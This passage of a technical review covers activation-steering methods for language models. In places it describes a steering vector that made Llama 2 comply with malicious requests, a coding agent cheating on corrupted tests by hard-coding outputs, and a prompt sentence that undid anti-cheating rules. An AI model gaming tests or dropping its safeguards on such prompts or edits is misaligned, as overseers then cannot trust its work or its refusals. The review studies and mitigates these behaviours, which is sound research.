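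Timing may explain part of the failure. At the end of the prompt, a probe for overthinking reaches only 54.4% balanced accuracy, so most of the signal appears while the model writes. The vectors, however, come largely from finished answers. Liu also tried steering only at tokens where a probe gave a low probability of a correct answer. This did not help on 300 questions, partly because the probe predicted a wrong answer at 93% of tokens.

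### Overlap with the rest of the task

Liu's main explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps with directions the model needs to answer questions at all. To measure the overlap, Liu computed a vector v for each type of failure and averaged them into a shared vector s. The specificity ratio is the fraction of v's squared length that remains after removing its component along s:

specificity = |v − proj_s(v)|² / |v|²

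The ratio is 0 when v is parallel to s and 1 when v is perpendicular to it. The overthinking vector had a ratio of 0.119, so 88% of its squared length lay along s. The refusal vector, which did steer the model, had a ratio of 0.999.

Liu suggests the ratio as a possible warning sign before steering, but notes that it rests on a comparison of two directions. The comparison is also weak because the shared vector comes from medical errors, so almost any direction unrelated to them will score near 1. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions would score above 0.999 on average, even though there is no reason to expect it to steer the model. A high ratio is therefore no evidence that steering will work, though a low one may be a bad sign.

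The erasure test is better evidence of overlap. Liu computed the overthinking direction as a difference of means and removed it by projection at layer 16. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points (p = 0.01), with 131 answers changing from wrong to right and 177 from right to wrong. On a subset of 300 questions, accuracy fell by 3.9 points, whereas removing ten random directions, one at a time, raised it by 0.3 points on average and lowered it by 2.0 at worst. Liu's abstract calls the procedure LEACE, but it is ordinary projection, and the full LEACE edit has not been tested.

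The direction therefore matters for answering medical questions, unlike the least-squares direction for birth years. This may be because the failure signal shares a direction with useful computation, or because correct reasoning needs the direction. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, but either would make it hard to correct the failures by pushing every activation the same way.

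### A nonlinear map that helped a little

In an appendix, Liu replaced the fixed vector with a small neural network f that computes a different edit for each activation, h′ = h + f(h). Liu trained f to move the activations of overthinking answers towards the average activation of correct answers, with a penalty for moving the activations of correct answers. Both parts of this objective are defined on activations, not on the model's output.

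With the network inserted at layer 16, accuracy on the test questions rose from a baseline of 66.8% to 69.7% (p = 0.025). The network corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 correct ones wrong, which is 8.2% of all questions, or about 12% of those the unsteered model got right. Accuracy rose only slightly even though the network halved the distance between the overthinking activations and the correct average.

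The gain is promising but uncertain, because Liu's generation settings include some randomness and the unsteered baseline ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs, a wider spread than the gain. Liu also did not test a control network trained on shuffled labels. Liu attributes the improvement to nonlinearity, but the network also differs from the fixed vectors in its training objective. Testing a linear map trained with the same objective would show which of these differences caused the improvement.

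### Comparing the probe with the model's own answers

Before trying to steer a model, researchers can test whether it uses the readable information in its ordinary answers. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) did this in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, using engineering sketches written as text. The task was to label the relation between two shapes with one of eight options, such as parallel, tangent or no constraint. For the same pairs of shapes, a probe read the relation from the activations and the model was prompted to name it.

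Across eight models, the probes scored between 0.68 and 0.73 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every label equal weight. The models' own answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34, where chance is 0.125. Mistral-7B output "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for such label biases raised the models' scores to 0.14–0.38, still far below the probes'.

Steering did not close the gap. The researchers added a difference-of-means vector to the activations of three models, aiming to change "no constraint" to "parallel". At the highest strength, it produced the target label in 0–7% of cases, compared with 0.5–8.2% for random directions. A vector for a property of the whole sketch never produced its target. The researchers set the strength in absolute units rather than relative to the length of the activations, so stronger steering might have had more effect. But random vectors did about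 as well, so the few successes are not evidence that the vector controlled the label.

Fine-tuning worked much better. Liang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, on 400 labelled pairs, and the same three models' scores rose from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70. A classifier given only the sketch's numbers and the same 400 labels reached at most 0.48. The pretrained activations evidently hold useful information about the relations. But fine-tuning can also create new features, so its success doesn't prove that the models already represented the relations and only lacked a way to express them.

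The study also includes an intervention that shows how information reaches the layer where the probe reads it. The researchers added noise to one shape's input, then restored its original activation at a single layer. Doing this at layer 4 recovered the probe's original prediction in 75–84% of cases. Because the test measured the probe's prediction and not the model's answer, it leaves open whether the model itself uses that information.

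### Steering when the answer is not readable

A direction can also change behaviour without being readable. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Each vector is the difference in mean activations between prompts with 15 worked examples and prompts with none. The study covered 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a word's plural, in each of six models, for a total of 72 combinations.

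Nadaf tested readability with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer to see which tokens it makes most likely. Nadaf counted steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%, and an answer as readable if it appeared among the lens's top ten tokens more than 10% of the time at the best layer. Steering and the lens both succeeded in 58 combinations and both failed in one. Steering alone succeeded in ten, and the lens alone in three. For capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the lens found the answer in at most 5.6% of cases.

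The lens can read only what is already in the form the output step uses, so Nadaf also trained a nonlinear probe, with a control trained on shuffled answers. The probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. For the first letter of a word in Gemma-2-9B-IT, the probe's top ten included the right letter 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the lens. None of the methods Nadaf tried could read the answer in the other five cases, but Nadaf did not try an ordinary linear probe.

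The lens and the nonlinear probe test for the answer, such as "Paris", while the vector seems to encode the task, such as "name the capital". The vector works best when added in early layers, and later layers then compute the answer. The results therefore show that failing to find an answer in the activations is weak evidence that steering cannot produce it. They are not an example of a single direction that steers a property but cannot be used to detect it.

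### Predicting where steering will work

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) predicts how well steering will work from how often the logit lens's top token at a given layer is the correct answer. Billa built 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible classes of answer, and steered with differences of means. Across five models, the highest lens accuracy for a concept had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest increase in the target token's probability. An ordinary probe was a much worse guide. In Gemma-2-2B it classified more than 93% of examples correctly at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect.

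Billa explains this by treating the output step as roughly linear. Under that approximation, adding a vector d to an activation shifts the output by the output step's response to d, so the target token gains probability only if that shift favours it. The approximation ignores the layers between the edit and the output, so it suits late layers best.

Part of the correlation comes from concepts that the lens cannot read and that don't steer at all. Among concepts with lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, and 0.84 to 0.93 in three other models. The method also picked the best or nearly the best layer for four of five broader groups of prompts. For the fifth, geography, it picked layer 25, where steering had 0.1% of the effect it had at layer 22.

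Off-target effects followed a similar pattern. Billa divided the gain in the target's probability by the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts. For sequences such as days of the week, this ratio was 1.31 at the layer the lens recommended and zero at the middle layer, a common default. For arithmetic, the ratios were 0.84 and 0.09, respectively.

Billa goes further and predicts that difference-of-means steering fails where only a nonlinear probe can read a concept, and that no method works where even that probe fails. Nadaf's ten exceptions include five of each kind, yet a difference of means steered all of them. The most likely reason is that Billa's vectors push the model towards one particular answer, while Nadaf's change which task it performs. The logit lens is therefore a useful guide for pushing a model towards a known token, but a low score does not rule out changing a broader behaviour.

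### Parasite features

A direction learned from its effects, as in DAS, avoids the main weakness of probes. But even if intervening on a direction changes the output as intended, this does not prove that the model normally uses that direction. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how optimisation can combine two unrelated directions, one that reflects the input and one that drives the output.

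Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first records the gender of a sentence's subject, −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and has no influence on the next verb. The second controls the verb, which is singular when the coordinate is negative and plural when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, with activations (−1, −0.5) for the man and (1, −0.5) for the woman. A swap along v = (1, 1)/√2, with the man as base and the woman as source, replaces the man's projection on v with the woman's. The projections differ by √2, so the swap adds (1, 1) to the man's activation, giving (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. From the output alone, the model seems to have a feature through which female subjects cause plural verbs, although gender never affects the verb in normal use.

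Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can always build such a parasite feature if the two directions exist and the inputs separate widely enough along the first. They then trained one for gender and verb number in Pythia-1B. A more worrying case was addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where researchers had reasonably proposed that the model stores whether to carry a one. Swaps through the learned map changed the tens digit as predicted, but the prompts differed along one direction while the output changed along a perpendicular one. In a genuine case, where the subject's number controls the verb's number, each prompt already lay in the region that produced its own answer.

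Removing the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found lowered addition accuracy only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces left it at 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on the subspace for addition, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers also used the same carry information to change sums by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not do.

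These experiments used maps slightly more flexible than standard DAS, which allows only rotations. Rotations alone did not produce the parasite features consistently, though the paper proves that they can under stricter conditions. This makes the birth-year direction found by DAS less suspect. Its closeness to a ridge probe is also reassuring, because fitting the probe used no information about the output except to choose λ. A more direct test would be to remove that direction and check whether the model still gives correct birth years.

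A parasite feature may still be useful to someone who only wants to control a model, since half of it drives the output. The other half, which tracks the input, helps only when the edit is a swap. In the gender example, half the squared length of a fixed vector along v would lie along a coordinate that has no effect on the verb but may affect something else, such as the choice of pronoun.

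## Experiments that raise a target behaviour and suppress the current one

The procedure that learns a direction in distributed alignment search can also train a steering vector. It needs only examples of text that should become more likely, and no probe. Many newer methods also use examples of text that should become less likely, such as the reply the model would have given without steering.

### Training a vector through a frozen model

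The model's weights stay fixed, and only the vector v changes:

1. The researcher chooses a layer and collects prompts, each with a text the model should produce and often a text it should avoid.
2. They start v at zero or at a random value, and add it to the activations at that layer while the model reads a prompt and its text.
3. The later layers compute a probability for each token of the text. A loss function combines these into one number, which is lower when the model is closer to the desired behaviour.
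4. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to v. Since the same αv goes into many token positions, this gradient is α times the sum of the gradients at those positions.
5. An optimiser changes v slightly to lower the loss. Many methods also limit the length of v, either by shortening it whenever it passes a maximum or by adding a penalty on |v|² to the loss.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat, often for hundreds of rounds. During training, the model scores text that the researcher supplies rather than generating its own, so each token's probability depends on the supplied words before it. When the model later generates text, it continues from its own words, and the vector may have a different effect.

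Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, trained a separate vector for each sentence they wanted the smallest GPT-2 to write. Their loss was the sentence's negative log-probability, so training made the target text more likely without specifying any text to suppress. Vectors added in the middle of the network reproduced the sentences almost perfectly, even when added only at the first token. They scored above 99 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the target text on a scale up to 100. Vectors added to the embeddings scored 34, and those added just before the output step scored 7.

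A single vector can therefore control a great deal of text. The 768 entries in a GPT-2 activation are evidently enough to specify a whole sentence, so there is a risk that a vector trained on one text will encode its wording instead of the behaviour it illustrates. However, the vectors had some more general structure. Subramani and colleagues averaged the vectors for 100 positive restaurant reviews and for 100 negative ones, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding twice this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" changed the last word to "tasty". Larger multiples often made the text repetitive.

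### Training on pairs of responses

Bidirectional preference optimisation (BiPO) trains on pairs. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, collected questions with two complete responses each, one showing the target behaviour and one showing its opposite. Let M(v) be the change that v causes in the target response's log-probability, minus the change it causes in the opposite response's. BiPO minimises the average of

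−log σ(dβM(dv))

where β is 0.1 and d is +1 or −1, chosen at random for each batch. When d is +1, training favours the target response with v added. When d is −1, it favours the opposite response with v subtracted.

Training starts at v = 0, where the gradient of M is a − b. Here a and b are the output gradients for the target response and its opposite. This is the margin direction from worked example 2, averaged over many prompts. As v grows, backpropagation recomputes the gradients at the edited activations, so training can account for curvature, which a single gradient does not capture.

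The random sign makes training favour vectors whose effect reverses when their sign does. If the loss were linear in M, averaging over both signs would leave only M(v) − M(−v), up to a constant factor, so any effect that is the same for adding and subtracting v would cancel out.

As in worked example 2, v can increase this margin by suppressing the current behaviour, without making the target more likely. If v lowers the target's log-probability by 1 and the opposite's by 5, M rises from 0 to 4 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51.

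Cao and colleagues compared BiPO with contrastive activation addition, which computes its vector from the activations at an answer letter. When they forced Llama 2 7B Chat to answer with the letter for a harmful option and let it continue, it often went on to refuse, and for jailbreaking it did so with every training example. The contrastive vector therefore represented the choice of a letter, while the model's behaviour after that letter was the opposite of the option it stood for.

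The unsteered model never complied with malicious requests. Adding the BiPO vector raised compliance to 73%, while adding the contrastive vector or another built from freely worded pairs left it at 0%. An adversarial suffix raised the unsteered model's compliance to 16%. Subtracting the BiPO vector reduced this to 0%, while subtracting the other two resulted in 16% and 3%, respectively.

These results show a problem with the particular contrasts, not with differences of means in general. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) uses a difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions, which earlier work had found highly effective for controlling refusals. Cao and colleagues also report the jailbreaking results at only one strength per vector. They checked general knowledge for four persona vectors, and MMLU accuracy stayed between 45.4% and 46.0%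 (45.9% without steering). They did not check it for the jailbreaking vector, whose effect was much more drastic.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that BiPO keeps the model too close to its original predictions. Much of the text people want from steering is very unlikely under the unsteered model, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. Their loss, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), drops the comparison with the unsteered model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. It also gives the target response extra weight when that response is much less likely than the original response under the unsteered model.

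To promote a concept, RePS adds v at a strength drawn at random from a fixed set, which made training more stable. To suppress the concept, it caps the activation's projection on v at zero. BiPO instead assumes that the opposite of a behaviour lies in the opposite direction, which is doubtful for a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Some behaviours have several alternatives and no clear opposite. In *PIVOT*, Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-9B towards seven kinds of tutoring move, such as giving a hint or asking students to explain their reasoning. In each round, the model wrote replies with the current vectors and a judge model labelled them. Training used replies with the intended move as the preferred texts and replies with any other move as the rejected ones. The loss gave more weight to the moves that the model most often produced by mistake. Each round therefore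 suppressed the wrong moves that the model was making at that point in training.

In a study with 30 teachers, 73.3% preferred a steered conversation to an unsteered one. The comparison was biased towards steering because the teachers had adjusted the controls and regenerated the steered conversation until they were satisfied. The unsteered model also wasn't told to use the chosen moves, so the study shows that teachers liked having the controls, but not that the vectors work better than a prompt.

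### Separate losses for promotion and suppression

A loss with a separate term for each text avoids the substitution that BiPO allows. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used one to stop a model from cheating on programming tasks. For a text with tokens y₁, y₂, …, let p_k be the probability the steered model gives to token y_k after the preceding tokens. The promotion and suppression losses are

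L⁺ = −Σ log p_k

L⁻ = −Σ log(1 − p_k)

The approach comes from Dunefsky and Cohan's *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs* (2025), which trained each vector on one example. Meek and colleagues trained one vector on a whole set of examples and added a stopping threshold λ. They minimised

J(v) = Σ max(0, L⁻ − λ)² + Σ max(0, L⁺ − λ)²

where the first sum runs over the texts to suppress and the second over the texts to promote. Once a text's loss falls below λ, which they set to 5, it stops affecting the vector unless its loss rises again. Texts far above the threshold have the most influence, because the gradient of each squared term is proportional to L − λ.

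For a promoted sentence of 20 tokens, a loss of 5 means a geometric mean probability of about 0.78 per token, so the sentence is a likely but not certain continuation. Meek and colleagues introduced the threshold because further training can push some examples into incoherence.

The form of L⁻ makes this a real danger. The loss is largest for tokens with a probability near 1, and many of those have nothing to do with the behaviour. If the model has written the first half of a word, the second half may have a probability of 0.999 whether or not the model is about to cheat. That token alone contributes 6.9 to the loss. Lowering its probability would make the model misspell the word without making it behave honestly. The threshold limits this pressure but doesn't remove it, because one such token can keep a text's loss above 5.

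The gradient of L⁻ shrinks as a token becomes less likely. Its derivative with respect to the token's log-odds is the token's probability, p_k, so a token with probability 0.01 contributes almost nothing. Minimising log p_k instead would keep pushing log p_k towards minus infinity.

### Training against cheating

The experiments used Qwen3.5-27B as a coding agent on ImpossibleBench, which corrupts the tests for ordinary programming problems so that no correct program can pass. A model can pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. An honest model submits a correct program that fails, or reports that the tests are wrong.

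Meek and colleagues started with 24 recorded runs in which the model had cheated. A judge model selected the sentences from the recorded reasoning that committed to cheating and left out those that only considered it. This gave 108 sentences to suppress, from 13 of the runs. The researchers paired each with the same six sentences to promote, all of which rejected cheating and mentioned an honest submission or attempt.

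Using several wordings makes the vector less likely to promote only the opening words of one reply, but all six sentences began with "I", and five with "I should". The runs were too long for backpropagation, at around 80,000 tokens each, so training used only the latest user message and the model's reasoning after it. The vectors therefore had to work in much longer contexts than they were trained on.

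The researchers trained one vector for adding and another for capping, each for 25 steps, and limited the length of the added vector to 24. They compared these vectors with a difference-of-means direction built from sentences where the model cheated and sentences where it declined to. Steering with this direction also moves activations both towards declining and away from cheating. They also compared the vectors with a prompt that listed rules against cheating.

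Each setting was tested on 30 problems, with two runs on the impossible version of each problem and two on the original, for 60 runs per version. The table shows selected results with 90% confidence intervals. Strengths are in units of activation length, and caps limit the projection onto the cheating direction.

| Method | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved normal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% (18–37) | 60% (49–70) | 75% (65–83) |
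| Prompt with rules | 2% (0–7) | 78% (68–86) | 77% (67–84) |
| Difference of means, added at 4 | 2% (0–7) | 88% (80–94) | 70% (60–79) |
| Difference of means, added at 6 | 0% (0–4) | 78% (68–86) | 77% (67–84) |
| Difference of means, capped at −8 | 3% (1–10) | 72% (61–80) | 77% (67–84) |
| Difference of means, capped at −16 | 0% (0–4) | 85% (76–91) | 73% (63–82) |
| Optimised vector, added at 12 | 0% (0–4) | 88% (80–94) | 77% (67–84) |
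| Optimised vector, added at 16 | 0% (0–4) | 92% (84–96) | 82% (72–88) |
| Optimised vector, added at 20 | 0% (0–4) | 95% (88–98) | 72% (61–80) |
| Optimised vector, capped at −8 | 2% (0–7) | 75% (65–83) | 63% (53–73) |

Almost every method in the table nearly eliminated cheating, and the difference of means reduced it as much as the optimised vector did. The rise from 75% to 82% on normal tasks amounts to only four more solved runs out of 60. The rate went from 77% to 82% to 72% as strength increased, which looks more like chance than a trend. A different kind of vector, which left cheating at 22%, also reached 82% on normal tasks. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat two runs on the same problem as independent.

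The optimised vector's clearest advantage is in honest submissions, with rates of 88–95% across its three strengths, compared with 77–88% across the four strengths of the difference of means. This advantage partly reflects the training objective, since the promoted sentences told the model to submit. The choice of layer favoured the difference of means, because the researchers chose the layer by how well that direction separated cheating from declining and used that layer for every method.

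Capping worked less well with the optimised vectors, even when they were trained through the cap. It reduced cheating to 0–3%, but success on normal tasks fell to 63–70%, compared with 72–77% when the researchers capped the difference of means.

The prompt did about as well as most of the vectors. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are easier to undo than steering, and show that adding one sentence telling the model to disregard such rules restored most of the cheating. They did not test the steered models with that sentence, so the result does not show that steering is harder to undo.

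### Transfer to tasks outside programming

Meek and colleagues also tested the vectors on School of Reward Hacks, a set of natural-language tasks whose stated requirements a model can meet without doing what the user wants. They used 91 tasks to choose new strengths and thresholds, and 309 for the test. They also trained new optimised vectors on the original cheating sentences, with the promoted sentences rewritten to remove any mention of submitting or attempting anything. A judge model marked each answer as cheating, degenerate (unusable text), or honest and complete.

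| Added vector | Cheated | Honest and complete | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 4% |
| Difference of means | 28% | 72% | 1% |
| Optimised, original | 23% | 67% | 11% |
| Optimised, new sentences, strength 24 | 12% | 82% | 6% |
| Optimised, new sentences, strength 28 | 6% | 83% | 11% |

The original optimised vector transferred no better than the difference of means. It reduced cheating slightly more, but made one answer in nine unusable and produced a smaller share of good answers. The retrained vector did much better. Since the researchers wrote its promoted sentences for this kind of task, its results show how easily they could adapt an optimised vector rather than how far an existing vector generalises. Raising its strength from 24 to 28 halved cheating but barely increased the share of good answers, because more answers became degenerate.

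The optimised vectors were also hard to interpret. A tool that lists the tokens most associated with a direction gave "trick" and "disguised" for the cheating side of the difference of means, but mostly digits, brackets and unrelated fragments for the optimised vectors. The researchers suggest that optimisation finds a new way to produce the behaviour instead of combining existing concepts. This makes it harder for users to check what a vector will do before deploying it.

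All of these results come from a single model, and judge models supplied the labels. For the original cheating labels, the judge matched human annotators well but imperfectly, with an F1 score of 0.78.

### Searching without a named target

Vector training can also do without example responses. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024) looks for vectors that change the model's later activations as much as possible. In its simplest form, the method maximises

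|z(v) − z(0)| with |v| = R

where z(v) is the activation at a later layer after adding v at an early one, and R is a fixed length. The objective moves the model away from what it is currently doing without specifying a replacement. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and the method can also require each new vector to be orthogonal to the earlier ones.

At moderate values of R, some vectors changed the model's behaviour while keeping its text fluent. One vector, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, made Qwen-1.8B-Base reason step by step and raised its accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%. Random vectors of the same length usually only changed the wording of the original answer.

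This contrast suggests why one example can be enough. A short vector cannot add a new computation to the model, so if it has a large effect, it must lie along a direction the later layers already respond to. Those layers use the same weights on every prompt, so they may respond to the vector on other prompts too. This argument depends on limiting the vector's length. Subramani and colleagues set no such limit and aimed for the exact words of one sentence, so their algorithm could much more easily find a vector that works only for that sentence.

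A large change is not always useful, however. In an experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, most of the 32 vectors only made the model rephrase its answers. Someone still has to read the outputs to find the useful vectors, and the evidence for their quality is mostly examples. The arithmetic result is one of the few with a measured success rate.

A linear approximation makes the search cheaper. For small v,

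z(v) ≈ z(0) + Jv

where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the later activation with respect to the earlier one. Among vectors of a given length, the one that maximises |Jv| is the top right singular vector of J. With activations of 4,096 numbers, J has almost 17 million entries, but power iteration finds this vector without computing them all. It starts with a random v, replaces it with JᵀJv rescaled to unit length, and repeats. If J simply multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, a start at (1, 1) gives directions proportional to (9, 1), (81, 1) and (729, 1), which quickly approach (1, 0).

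The approximation does not distinguish v from −v, because both change the later activation by the same amount. Like any gradient, it is also accurate only for small steps. The full search can find vectors whose effect appears only at length R, but it needs many more training steps.

### Does suppression add anything?

None of these studies isolates the contribution of the suppression term. Meek and colleagues did not train a vector on the promoted sentences alone. Cao and colleagues varied only the layer and the amount of training. A simple experiment would be to train three vectors with the same examples and length limit, one with promotion only, one with suppression only and one with both.

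Promoting one sentence also makes others less likely, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. If training raises the probability of the promoted sentence's first distinctive word to 0.9, the model has at most a 0.1 chance of starting the cheating sentence there instead. The suppression term matters more when the model has already begun the unwanted sentence, or when it writes the promoted sentence and then cheats anyway. The term's usefulness could therefore depend heavily on how well the promoted texts match what the model would naturally write. In Meek and colleagues' data, promoted texts outnumbered suppressed ones by six to one, so promotion may account for most of the training signal.

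Wu and colleagues made the closest comparison, training the same type of vector with three methods: a promotion-only loss, BiPO and RePS. RePS scored above the promotion-only loss in all six tests. BiPO, which also suppresses the original response, scored far below both in the four tests that included it, so adding a suppression term does not guarantee improvement. RePS's higher scores may not come from its suppression term, because RePS also changes the weighting, normalises for length and trains the reverse direction.

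Cheng and colleagues compared how three refusal vectors work inside Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B when applied at the same layer: a difference of means, a vector trained only to promote a response, and a vector trained on preferences between two responses. For each vector, they found a small set of connections between the model's parts, called a circuit, that reproduces at least 85% of the steering effect. These circuits contained about a tenth of the connections.

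The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, yet their circuits overlapped by roughly 90%. A circuit found with one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large reproduced less than 10%. Training with a suppressed response evidently did not change the mechanism behind refusal steering. The researchers built the circuits from responses where steering had succeeded, so this training could still affect reliability or side effects.

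Two studies of other kinds of edit suggest that suppressing the current behaviour helps less than raising the target one. One of them, *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), compared strengthening the most useful units in a model's activations with weakening the least useful ones. On three sets of commonsense questions, strengthening raised Llama 2 7B Chat's accuracy by 5.1, 12.0 and 2.4 percentage points, while weakening raised it by 2.8, 0.8 and 2.2. These results are weak evidence about the loss L⁻, because weakening units that contribute little is different from suppressing a behaviour the model shows.

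*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) edits internal features to replace one answer with another, and records separately whether the old answer disappears and whether the new one appears. In the default setting, the most common outcome in all four subject areas (36–66% of cases) was that the old answer disappeared but the new one did not appear, and the model produced generic or incoherent text instead. Editing even random sets of features was enough to remove the old answer, so a fall in the current behaviour is weak evidence that an edit targets the right features. For the same reason, honest submissions and solved tasks in Meek and colleagues' experiments are more informative than the cheating rate.

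## Experiments in which the steering direction depends on the input

An optimised vector is fixed once training ends, as a difference of means is, so every prompt gets the same edit. Other methods compute the edit while the model runs, using the current activation. This requires extra computation at each token and gives the edit more ways to raise a classifier's score without changing the model's behaviour.

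### Plug and Play Language Models

Steering in a direction that depends on the input is older than steering vectors. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) steered a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 by attaching a small attribute model, which scores how strongly the text shows a property. For topics, the score was the log of the total probability that GPT-2 gave to a list of topic words. For sentiment, it came from a one-layer classifier applied to the average of GPT-2's output activations.

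Before each new token, the method runs GPT-2, computes the attribute score, and backpropagates to the keys and values, the stored vectors that attention uses to access earlier tokens. It moves these vectors a small step along the gradient, repeats this 3 to 10 times, and samples the next token. The sentiment classifier is linear, but the direction depends on the input because the gradient passes through GPT-2's nonlinear layers.

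The attribute score does not measure whether the text is readable, and Dathathri and colleagues warn that if nothing else constrains the steps, they soon produce text that merely fools the classifier. They therefore added a penalty on the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the edit, which makes this an early example of a dual objective. They also sampled from a weighted geometric mean of the edited and unedited probabilities.

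Human raters judged whether each text had the intended property and scored its fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Unedited, best of several samples | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient steps | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradient steps, best of several samples | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

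For topics, most of the improvement came from the gradient steps. For sentiment, picking the best of several unedited samples worked as well as the gradient steps and kept the text much more fluent, but combining the two worked far better than either alone. The same method reduced the rate of toxic output after adversarial prompts from 63.6% to 4.6%. On three ordinary prompts that named ethnic or religious groups, toxicity fell for two and rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

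The study has no fixed-vector baseline, so its results do not show what the input-dependent direction added. The method also took a lot of compute, since every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the language model. Most later methods attach the classifier directly to the activation they edit, so the gradient passes through the classifier alone. This takes much less compute, but the gradient does not account for the later layers.

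### K-Steering: one classifier for many behaviours

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, wanted to steer several attributes at once, where adding up separate vectors often fails. Their method, K-Steering, trains one neural network g on activations from a single layer. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and gives each of K labels a score. At run time, the user names the labels to raise (T⁺) and the labels to lower (T⁻), and the method computes

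L(h) = −(average score of T⁺) + (average score of T⁻)

h′ = h − α∇L(h)

This is the margin direction from worked example 2, with the gradients taken from a classifier and recomputed for each activation. The loss has no term to protect other behaviour.

The network's hidden units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. As long as the same units are active, the scores are linear in h, so the gradient is constant. K-Steering therefore divides activation space into many regions and uses one fixed direction in each.

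The researchers built two datasets. ToneBank has 1,184 questions that a model can answer in six tones, such as expert or casual, and DebateMix has 978 debate questions and ten rhetorical styles. The main baseline, contrastive activation addition, averaged the vectors for the wanted labels. For each method, the researchers found the largest steering strength at which a judge model still rated the text coherent. The table shows the increase in the probability of the wanted labels after steering at one layer with one gradient step, as measured by a separate classifier on the model's last layer.

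| Wanted labels | Method | ToneBank, OLMo 2 7B | ToneBank, Llama 3.2 3B | ToneBank, Mistral 7B | DebateMix, OLMo 2 7B | DebateMix, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contrastive addition | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 1 | K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Contrastive addition | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 2 | K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
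| 3 | Contrastive addition | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 3 | K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Oozeer and colleagues write that K-Steering did better in every case, but contrastive addition did better for Mistral with two tones. K-Steering's advantage was largest for single labels, although the method was designed for combinations. With three labels, neither method raised the probability by as much as 0.1.

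The last-layer classifier has the same design as the one that supplies the gradient, so an edit that exploits a weakness in one may also raise the score of the other. The researchers checked this with a judge model that evaluated the text. They selected 15 cases in which the classifier scores for K-Steering and contrastive addition differed most. K-Steering had the higher classifier score in all 15, but the judge ranked it higher in ten and contrastive addition higher in the other five.

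These experiments mostly tested raising labels. A smaller experiment tested raising one label while lowering another, using six pairs of debate styles in Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers applied both K-Steering and contrastive addition at every layer and tried strengths from 0.1 to 30. A judge model's score, which combines success rate, strength of effect and coherence, averaged 0.75 for K-Steering and 0.78 for contrastive addition. Contrastive addition, a linear method, therefore did just as well on this task when it could use all layers and a wide range of strengths, though six pairs are too few to detect a modest difference.

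To lower a single label, K-Steering reverses the activation's component along the gradient instead of removing it. This did better than removing the difference-of-means direction for six of ten debate styles, but did worse for five of six tones and tied on the sixth. Reversing a component moves the activation twice as far as removing it, so the debate results do not isolate the benefit of using the gradient.

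On 171 MMLU questions, K-Steering's average accuracy matched the unsteered model's to three decimal places in all six comparisons, while contrastive addition lowered accuracy by up to 4.5 points. K-Steering's edit may be highly specific, or it may have been too weak to change any answers. Its loss averages over all token positions, which divides the gradient at each position by the length of the text. The same α therefore changes the activations at each position less on long prompts, and these prompts each included three worked examples.

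Gradient steps at run time add little to the model's computation. For an activation of 3,000 numbers, one step takes about 1.7 million multiplications, hundreds of times the work of adding a vector. A model with 3 billion parameters uses about 3 billion multiplications per token, so one step at one layer adds less than 0.1%.

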